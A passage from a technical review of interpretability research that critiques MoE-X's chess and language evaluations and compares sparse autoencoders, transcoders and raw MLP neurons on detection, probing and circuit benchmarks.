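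The best SAE from Karvonen and colleagues, trained on a chess model with the same number of layers, scores slightly higher than MoE-X on both metrics, at 0.48 and 0.85. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses these scores as the reference for chess. But MoE-X scores higher than the weaker SAE results in Karvonen and colleagues' appendix, 0.41 and 0.67, on both metrics.

Small differences between the two papers may not mean much, because Yang and colleagues don't specify which characters they recorded activations at. Karvonen and colleagues record only at the period before White's move, because chess models keep track of "my" pieces and "your" pieces rather than white and black ones. Recording at every character would make a neuron for "my knight on f3" look like a poor detector of white knights, since it would stand for a black knight half the time.

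Yang and colleagues also don't say whether they follow Karvonen and colleagues in leaving out pieces on their starting squares. Counting these pieces would inflate every score. The low scores of SoLU and GEGLU suggest that Yang and colleagues left them out, because even weak models should find many of the pieces that haven't moved. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for rebuilding the board could lead to qualitatively different results.

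The plot compares MoE-X models that run one, two or four experts with dense models that have the same number of active parameters. According to Yang and colleagues, MoE-X scores higher at every size, especially on reconstruction. The claim that MoE-X beats the SAE on coverage must rest on the four-expert model, because the two-expert model scores only 0.428. If the largest dense model in the plot is the one that reached 0.53 in the width study, the four-expert model scores above 0.53 and beats the SAE.

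But MoE-X has far more total parameters. The dense model and its SAE have about 29 million weights, excluding embeddings. MoE-X, with eight experts per layer, has about 143 million and uses about 75 million of them when it runs four experts. A MoE-X model that runs one expert uses about 25 million, so perhaps the comparison was meant to match the SAE's total parameters with MoE-X's active parameters.

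If all the MoE-X models in the plot have eight experts, they store the same 16,384 neurons, and the larger models run more of them, which makes the layer less sparse. A likely reason the larger models score better is that each neuron is available more often. If the router uses all experts equally and independently of the fact being detected, a perfect detector has an F1 score of at most 0.22 with one expert running, 0.40 with two and 0.67 with four. Coverage could then rise without any neuron becoming more monosemantic.

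Yang and colleagues also argue that MoE-X is more faithful than an SAE because it has "100% loss recovery", compared with about 96 percent for the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues define this measure as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H_*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. For example, if the normal loss is 0.21 and zeros raise it to 1.21, an SAE that recovers 96 percent has a loss of 0.25. That increase of 0.04 would be nearly six times the gap between the best and worst models in the main table, so losing 4 percent can matter a good deal.

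MoE-X scores 100 percent by construction because its neurons are part of the model. Nothing has to be replaced to examine them, so $H_*$ equals $H_{\text{orig}}$. This is an advantage over an SAE, but the neurons of GPT-2, Switch and every other model have it too.

It also doesn't mean that one can explain all of the model's behaviour. To test how much of the model the *interpretations* capture, one could instead replace each neuron's activation with a prediction from the board facts it is supposed to detect, then measure the loss. MoE-X would not automatically score 100 percent on this test. One could also train an SAE on MoE-X itself. If the SAE found much cleaner features than the model's own neurons, those neurons would still be mixing features that an SAE can separate.

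### Training steps and repeated runs

The paper's main text gives the chess training as 60,000 steps with a final learning rate of 0.0001, but the appendix gives 600,000 steps and a final rate of 0.00003. At 100 games per step, 60,000 steps use less than 40 percent of the training games, while 600,000 steps go through all of them nearly four times. Coverage kept rising after the loss had levelled off, so the architectures might rank differently after ten times as many steps.

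According to the introduction, wide, sparse layers also increase the F1 score for "chess move prediction" by 25 percent. But the F1 scores in the study measure how well neurons detect pieces on the board, not how well a model predicts moves, and it is unclear which two scores the 25 percent figure is based on.

A larger problem is that the tables give one score per model, with no repeated runs or error bars. MoE-X's reconstruction score is 0.106 higher than Switch's and 0.166 higher than that of the longer-trained dense model. These gaps seem unlikely to be due to chance, provided all three models had comparable training. We can be much less confident in the differences in coverage.

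Yang and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. The paper's conference page shows no reviews or author replies, and there seems to be no published replication of the chess results. A replication would not need much hardware, since the original experiments ran on four A40 graphics cards. The most useful replication would train Switch and MoE-X several times each, both from scratch and from the same dense weights.

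## MoE-X on natural language

Yang and colleagues had no board facts to check their language models' neurons against, so they had another language model describe what each neuron responds to and then tested whether the description predicts when the neuron fires.

### Perplexity and active parameters

The training data was a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on 320 texts of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 33 billion tokens, or a little over three passes through the data. The small models have 12 layers and the medium ones have 24. Switch and MoE-X again run two of eight experts.

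| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| GPT-2 Small with an SAE inserted | 124M plus the SAE | 31.60 | 38.21 | 55.33 | 49.16 |
| Switch Small | 180M | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X Small | 180M | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
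| Switch Medium | 555M | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X Medium | 555M | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

The four right-hand columns give perplexities on different test sets, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that MoE-X achieves a better perplexity than GPT-2. It does at both sizes, but MoE-X Small uses 45 percent more parameters per token than GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium uses 57 percent more than GPT-2 Medium. These counts are consistent with each expert being as wide as the dense model's MLP, which would mean that running two experts adds a second MLP to every layer. In the chess experiments, the models used the same number of parameters per token.

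The two GPT-2 models allow a rough correction for size. If perplexity follows a straight line against size on logarithmic axes, a dense model with 180 million parameters would score about 20.6 on OpenWebText, and one with 555 million would score about 15.2. Size alone would then explain roughly two thirds of MoE-X Small's lead over GPT-2 and four fifths of MoE-X Medium's. MoE-X Small would still be ahead by 6 percent and MoE-X Medium by 3 percent, but the line is fitted to only two points, and the medium estimate lies outside their range. The dense models would also store far fewer weights than MoE-X Small, which stores about 520 million, and MoE-X Medium, which stores about 1.8 billion.

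Yang and colleagues don't say whether they upcycled the language models as they did the chess model. If they did, MoE-X also had more training than GPT-2.

Switch has the same number of active parameters as MoE-X, so it is the better baseline for judging how ReLU experts and the sparsity-aware router affect prediction. MoE-X Small's perplexity on OpenWebText is 6 percent higher than Switch Small's, while MoE-X Medium's is 4 percent lower than Switch Medium's. Switch does better in five of the eight comparisons and MoE-X in three. The changes therefore seem to worsen prediction only slightly, at least at these sizes.

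### How detection accuracy works

The interpretability test has four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, another collection of web text, and record when each neuron fires.
2. Show an *explainer* model 20 randomly chosen snippets that activate the neuron, each 32 tokens long. The explainer writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Collect 200 test texts. To get the 100 that activate the neuron, sort its activations by strength into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw ten texts from each. The other 100 do not activate it.
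4. Give a *scorer* model the description and five test texts at a time, and ask which of them activate the neuron.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct served as both explainer and scorer. *Detection accuracy* is the share of the scorer's 200 answers that are correct, so guessing gives 50 percent. If the scorer accepts 80 of the activating texts and rejects 95 of the others, the accuracy is 175/200, or 87.5 percent.

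Sampling from every decile answers part of Elhage and colleagues' objection to judging neurons by their strongest activations. If a neuron represents something different when it fires weakly, a description of its strong activations will fail on the lower deciles.

Detection accuracy can still be high for a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron fires for times of day in 60 percent of its activating texts and for currency symbols in the other 40 percent. If the description mentions only times of day, a perfect scorer gets 160 of the 200 texts right, or 80 percent. But about eight of the explainer's 20 snippets will contain currency symbols, so the explainer may well write "times of day or currency symbols", and then a perfect scorer gets 100 percent.

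The test also barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires only for "evening" and the description says "times of day", the scorer will wrongly accept a text containing "morning". Randomly chosen non-activating texts seldom contain "morning", so this mistake has little effect on the score.

GELU neurons are almost never exactly zero, so the results for GPT-2 and Switch depend on the cutoff for counting a neuron as firing. Yang and colleagues don't report a cutoff.

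### Results and labelled neurons

Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen features from each model, from layer 8 in the small models and layer 16 in the medium ones. They plot the accuracies by decile without listing the values. They report that MoE-X Small matches GPT-2 Small with an SAE, which they consider a strong baseline, and that MoE-X Medium surpasses it.

Averaging over randomly chosen neurons has an advantage over coverage, since the average describes the typical neuron and doesn't rise just because there are more neurons. However, it leaves out neurons that rarely or never fire, because testing a neuron requires enough texts that activate it.

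The paper lists 15 neurons from MoE-X Small with the explainer's labels. For example, neuron 457 in expert 2 responds to times of day ("evening", "afternoon", "morning"), neuron 89 in expert 5 responds to abbreviations with dots, such as "e.g.", and neuron 273 in expert 1 responds to currency symbols before numbers. Nearly all the others concern punctuation, capital letters or number formats. The accompanying texts are short, tidy sentences such as "The total cost was $100", so they may be illustrations of the labels rather than the web text that activated the neurons.

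These labels are easy to understand, but a simple text search could find most of the patterns they describe. They don't show whether MoE-X has neurons for more abstract concepts, which people usually need interpretability tools to find.

### Comparing a medium model with a small one

The claim that MoE-X is more interpretable than an SAE comes from comparing MoE-X Medium with an SAE from GPT-2 Small. The comparison doesn't include an SAE for GPT-2 Medium. At the small size, where both models have the same depth and the features come from the same layer, MoE-X and the SAE tie.

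A tie is still useful, since the SAE raises GPT-2's perplexity, while reading MoE-X's own neurons leaves its perplexity unchanged. But a tie doesn't support the abstract's word "surpassing". As in the chess study, the SAE is applied to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden neurons. The later section on Mixture of Wide Experts covers a comparison at the same site.

The SAE's interpretability score also depends on its settings. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that automated interpretability scores generally rose as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Using fewer active features often raised scores too. Yang and colleagues don't report the dictionary size or the number of active features for their language SAE, so a larger or sparser one might have beaten MoE-X Small, which has about 24,600 neurons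 per layer.

### Whether a described neuron affects the output

Detection accuracy measures how well a description matches a neuron's activations, but not how the neuron affects the model's predictions. The currency neuron might help the model predict a number after a dollar sign, or it might have almost no effect. This is easy to test in MoE-X because the neuron is part of the model, so one can set it to zero and measure how much the probability of a digit falls. Yang and colleagues report no such intervention, and they don't trace how neurons in different layers combine to produce a prediction.

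In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether features with good descriptions are also good for controlling a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. One was an automated interpretability score much like detection accuracy. The other measured *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. A judge model rated whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

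The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. In a randomly chosen pair of these SAEs, the one with better descriptions also steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the densest. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

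These results come from SAEs on the residual stream, and MoE-X's neurons may behave differently. If anything, the result for sparse SAEs is mildly encouraging for MoE-X. But the correlation is weak, and measuring effects directly would give better evidence and require only one change to the forward pass.

### Scores on random transformers

A more basic worry is that automated scores can be high for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

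- the normal trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output)
- a control that used the trained weights but replaced each input token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred

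Their set-up was close to the MoE-X one. They used text from RedPajama-v2 and the same Llama 3.1 70B model as explainer and scorer, and sampled 100 features per SAE. They reported detection scores and *fuzzing* scores. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. They expressed both scores as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

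In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control is close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues also say that the scores do not separate trained from random models in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which is close in size to GPT-2 Medium. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes they tested.

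The control helps to explain this. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, and later layers carry traces of it, so an SAE can find single-token features, which the explainer can describe easily. In one randomised model, a layer-12 feature fired on "small" and a layer-24 feature fired on "tasks". When the control removes these consistent vectors, the scores fall sharply.

Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on particular tokens by using entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the texts that activate it most, then

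$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. In the randomised models, entropy stayed lower, and features that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions. So the trained models had more complex features, but the average score did not reflect this.

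This is directly relevant to MoE-X because most of its labelled neurons respond to particular characters or token formats. Publishing each neuron's entropy alongside its detection accuracy would show how many respond to anything more than that.

Heap and colleagues also found that scores rose with model size in every version except the control, including the random ones, possibly because the SAEs grew along with the models. This weakens the comparison between MoE-X Medium and GPT-2 Small, since a larger model could score higher without having a more interpretable architecture.

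MoE-X's scores may still be meaningful despite this result. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on each random model, and that training can find whatever structure the tokens leave in the activations. The neurons of an untrained MoE-X would not be fitted to that structure. With random weights and no bias, each ReLU neuron would fire on about half of all tokens and would be hard to describe. Scoring an untrained MoE-X as a control would take little compute, and the trained model might well score higher.

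Chess provides stronger evidence, since SAEs on a random chess model scored far below those on a trained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that results on text differ because the sparse structure of text already corresponds to concepts. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, whereas a knight fork in chess is not necessarily rare, and no single character in the game's notation stands for it.

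### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In the *frozen decoder* version, each feature keeps a random output direction throughout training. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. In the *frozen encoder* version, the input weights that determine when a feature fires stay random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the output direction.

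On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder had an average automated score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. However, the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot, because the cosine limit of 0.8 lets each vector turn about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. A vector that starts perpendicular to a useful feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

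The frozen encoder is the more useful baseline for MoE-X, because its features resemble neurons with random input rows and a trained threshold. About 30 percent of these features scored above 0.7. Some neurons in any wide layer will therefore have acceptable descriptions even if training never shaped what they respond to, and a good architecture should do much better than this baseline.

Matching an SAE may not be a high standard either. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 present at a time, and trained SAEs on them, also with exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The SAEs still explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. If SAEs on language models miss rare features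 in the same way, MoE-X could match them and still miss those features.

### What SAE benchmarks add

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because no single score captures everything that people want from a feature dictionary. Besides automated interpretability and recovered loss, it has six tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to predict a known concept, such as a person's profession |
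| RAVEL | Whether swapping features can change one fact (Paris is in Japan) and leave others alone (Parisians speak French) |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature, such as "starts with S", has gaps that more specific features fill |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
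| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features for a subject removes knowledge of it and preserves other knowledge |

The tests often give conflicting results. Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 65,000 improved automated scores and reconstruction, but it worsened absorption for nearly every design and usually made it harder to remove an unwanted attribute. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split a general concept into many narrow ones. Each narrow feature is easy to describe, but following or removing the general concept requires finding all of them.

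A wide expert layer could have the same problem. If MoE-X has separate neurons for "$", "€" and "£" in each of several experts, all of them could get high detection scores. Someone who wanted to switch off the model's representation of currency would have to find them all. Yang and colleagues treat width as an advantage throughout, and detection accuracy would not show this drawback.

The benchmarks also have faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures by rerunning them with new random seeds, tracking their scores as the SAEs trained, and, where possible, comparing them with known features in artificial data. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal did badly. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets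 instead of 5, was the most reliable.

Automated interpretability came out in between. Rerunning it on the same SAE changed the score enough that Chanin considers differences below 0.016 unreliable. The metric also failed to distinguish similar SAEs once he accounted for variation between training runs. The artificial data could not help validate it, because a language model can't describe features unconnected to language. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who created that data, also consider benchmarks based on real language models too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design.

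The newer sparse probing and RAVEL tests look like the most useful additions to MoE-X's evaluation. Sparse probing would test neurons against concepts that people chose in advance, much as the chess evaluation tests them against facts about the board. Because it picks the best neuron for each concept, a fair comparison would need the same number of candidate neurons from every model. RAVEL would test how neurons affect the output. Running both tests on MoE-X, Switch and a GPT-2 with equal active parameters would show whether the neurons that are easy to describe are also useful for finding and changing what a model represents.

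## How dense models' own neurons compare with autoencoder features

MoE-X Small's tie with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is strong evidence for the new architecture only if ordinary neurons are much harder to interpret than SAE features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, provides typical evidence that they are. In a manual inspection of 50 random SAE features and 50 random MLP neurons, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons also favoured the features, and the features scored as more specific in an automated rating.

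Three later studies looked at dense models that nobody had trained for readability, and they found a much smaller gap.

### Neurons scored as if they were SAE features

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran hidden neurons through SAEBench. They treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its output column as the feature's direction, so they had nothing to train. They compared five language models with published SAEs fitted to the MLPs' outputs. They also tried keeping only the ten largest activations on each token, and used a model with random weights as a control. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons, the scores were:

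| Measure | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | SAE | Transcoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| RAVEL, other facts unchanged | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.985 | 0.940 | – |
| RAVEL, target fact changed | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.010 | – |
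| Spurious correlation removal | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Share of output variance explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

The SAE scores 0.072 higher than the full set of neurons on automated interpretability, but only 0.010 higher than the ten strongest neurons. The gap between the SAE and the ten strongest neurons is also 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Chanin considers differences below 0.016 on this measure unreliable. Ignoring the neurons' weak activations therefore removes most of the SAE's advantage.

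The absolute scores mean little. Ye and colleagues describe a test in which two of the 14 texts shown to the scorer activate the feature, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get 0.86, higher than any average in the table. The random model also scores close to the full set of neurons.

The RAVEL results are less impressive than they look. The SAE does best at leaving other facts unchanged, but an edit that does nothing would get a perfect score on that half of the test. The SAE is also the worst at changing the target fact, and no method changes it more than about 1 percent of the time. The SAE's clearest win is on spurious correlation removal, but Ye and colleagues found that its scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features they removed.

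One of the researchers also rated 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each feature most. The rater found a clear pattern in 14 of the raw neurons, 18 of the neurons under the top-10 rule, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. The samples are too small to distinguish the first three. The transcoder's lead is probably real, though it came mostly from features for surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Eleven of its features represented broader concepts, compared with eight of the raw neurons.

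### Tracing behaviour through neurons

A readable list of features is more useful if a few of them, together called a *circuit*, account for something the model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the sizes of circuits built from neurons and from SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". If the sentence has "manager" instead, the preference should reverse. The measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

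$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. For example, if the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the units in the circuit, which should remove the preference.

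To choose the units, they gave each one a score based on how much its activation $v$ changes between the original sentence $x$ and the altered one $x'$, and on how strongly the measure depends on it:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The common method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between the two activations; Arora and colleagues used ten. Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one backward pass because it treats the model as nearly linear around the original sentence. It holds the attention pattern, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of the activation function fixed. It also halves the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the input, since the calculation would otherwise count that product twice.

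They compared hidden neurons with the coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, and with SAEs trained at each of those three places. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, they were about as small as SAE circuits. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, though the abstract says about 100 are needed to control the behaviour. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

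Earlier circuit studies often used MLP output coordinates as their "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are. No activation function acts on those coordinates individually, so there is little reason for a model's features to line up with them.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron's activation usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

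These experiments show that few neurons matter for a given behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The agreement task changes only grammatical number, so a neuron that responded to both plural subjects and currency symbols would appear to respond only to plural subjects. Examining 23 hand-picked neurons out of 257 also gives little evidence of how readable the other 234 are.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

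If neurons do nearly as well as learned features, many learned features may themselves be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models have gated MLPs, like the GEGLU model in the chess tests. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are neuron $i$'s two dot products with the input, its activation is

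$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

A neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations often mean different things, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They keep only the strongest activations on each token, usually 32 to 128.

A transcoder feature has one input direction, so they needed a single input direction for each half of a neuron. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the activation is roughly $g_i u_i$. Its gradient is then

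$$\nabla a_i \approx u_i\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} + g_i\,W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, this points along $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ for positive activations and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ for negative ones. A transcoder feature counts as a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. Chance can't explain such matches, because the best of 20,000 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

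With the 0.6 threshold, neuron features make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary two-thirds of the way through the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and 37.1 percent at the same relative depth in the 27-billion-parameter model. Because they fire often, they account for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations, respectively. With the 0.7 threshold, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranges from 14 to 59 percent across the 13 transcoders, with a median of 51 percent.

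Ye and colleagues had found far less overlap. Only 3.2 percent of the transcoder features in their Gemma-2-2B layer matched a neuron, and 66 percent were clearly unlike any neuron. But they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for a match, and they didn't weight features by how often they fire. Their formula, as written, also counts only positive cosines as matches, so it would miss features that correspond to the negative half of a neuron.

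Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are also the most trustworthy part of a transcoder. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. The version with about 262,000 features had about 14,200 neuron features, and 89 percent of these reappeared in the second run, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. They also compared how the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. The cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, the same for neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the other features.

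### What learned features still add

The best case for transcoders comes largely from the same experiments. For instance, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a judge model ten texts for each of two features and asked which feature a further text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Elhage and colleagues warned about this weakness, and ignoring weak activations only hides it.

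Transcoders are also better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and found the single feature in the first six layers that best detected each pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with 0 percent for neurons. The result depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, two transcoder designs scored 2.6 and 21.7 percent, while neurons scored 0.6 percent.

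In all eight models, the best single neuron beat the best transcoder feature on average across 113 broader probing tasks, even though transcoders usually have more features to choose from. A dense layer seems to have neurons that correlate with common topics, but too few neurons to give each phrase its own.

In some cases a transcoder separates meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that represent red alone. Even the features that match neurons aren't exact copies, since in one layer they typically fire about a third as often as those neurons. A transcoder may therefore be selecting the cleaner part of a neuron's activity.

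The evidence that the remaining features are artefacts is also mixed. The main stability test used transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token. With transcoders that instead used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, about 67,000 features reappeared in a second run and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them.

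Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing 87 transcoder features involved in addition from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons reduced it to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these 24 artefacts, but the features evidently matter once the first 63 are gone.

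Finally, a layer's few strongest neurons don't reproduce its output well. In Gemma-2-2B, the top ten neurons explain 16 percent of the output's variance, compared with 70 percent for an SAE that uses about 100 features. In Gemma 3 4B, pruning the weaker neurons left an output that was a worse estimate of the original than a constant average would be. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected much of this error by training a linear map on the pruned output. The whole model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with a transcoder. However, they trained the map partly to keep those predictions close, while transcoders are trained to reproduce the layer's output.

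### How demanding the SAE standard is for MoE-X

Matching an SAE's detection accuracy on text is a fairly low standard. If a dense model's ten strongest neurons per token score within 0.010 of an SAE on a similar automated test, MoE-X could match an SAE without having neurons much easier to interpret than a dense model's. The more informative baseline is a dense model with its weak activations set to zero, so that it has as many active neurons as MoE-X.

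The SAE is harder to match on chess, where its coverage was well above that of a dense model with as many neurons. Ignoring weak activations is unlikely to close that gap, because coverage already uses the best threshold for each fact.

Wide, sparse training can still be useful. Pruning a dense model gives a readable approximation of a layer's output, whereas the active neurons in MoE-X produce that output exactly. Training might also clean up the weak activations that pruning discards, and a wider layer has more room for the narrow concepts that dense neurons lack.

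Ye and colleagues compared Pythia models with hidden layers of 2,048 to 20,480 neurons and found no consistent improvement with width on most measures. But every Pythia model has four hidden neurons per input dimension, so they were varying the size of the whole model while this ratio stayed fixed. In the chess experiments, coverage rose most when the ratio of hidden neurons to input dimensions increased.

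One comparison hints that more neurons help with narrow concepts. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 neurons in the routed experts of each layer, the text that most activated the best neuron contained the word pair in 20.1 percent of cases, against 0 percent in the dense Gemma 3 4B. But the two models differ in much more than width, and the larger one has about nine times as many neurons from which to pick the best.

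## A wide sparse MLP without experts

MoE-X is based on the premise that neurons in a wide hidden layer will be interpretable if few of them are active at once. Its router also limits which neurons can fire together, so results from MoE-X can't show whether width and sparsity are enough on their own. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a wide sparse layer without a router. All three had also worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of SAEs with random parts.

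### The model and the grid

The Sparse Transformer is a language model with five layers and token vectors of 256 entries. It learns from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLP is a ReLU layer with one extra step:

$$\mathbf{y} = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x})\big)$$

TopK works as it did in the dense chess models. With $K=2$, for example, the activations (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0). A neuron therefore stays active only if it matches the token better than nearly all the others, and TopK may keep an activation of 0.3 on one token but set it to zero on another.

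Others had already trained language models with this kind of activation. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports competitive performance with moderate increases in model size. Korznikov and colleagues add a grid of 35 models that varies width and sparsity separately. The hidden layer has $256 \times M$ neurons, where $M$ is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and $K$ is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They trained each model on about 4.9 billion tokens.

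The main Sparse Transformer model has $M=32$ and $K=8$, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer, or about 0.1 percent, are active on any token. In the chess version of MoE-X, about 1 percent are active. The Sparse Transformer is a test of the premise at much higher sparsity than MoE-X reached.

### Separating width from sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues measured readability with a smaller detection test than the one for MoE-X. They scored 100 random neurons per model on 20 texts each, ten of which activated the neuron, and used GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. As in the MoE-X test, random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

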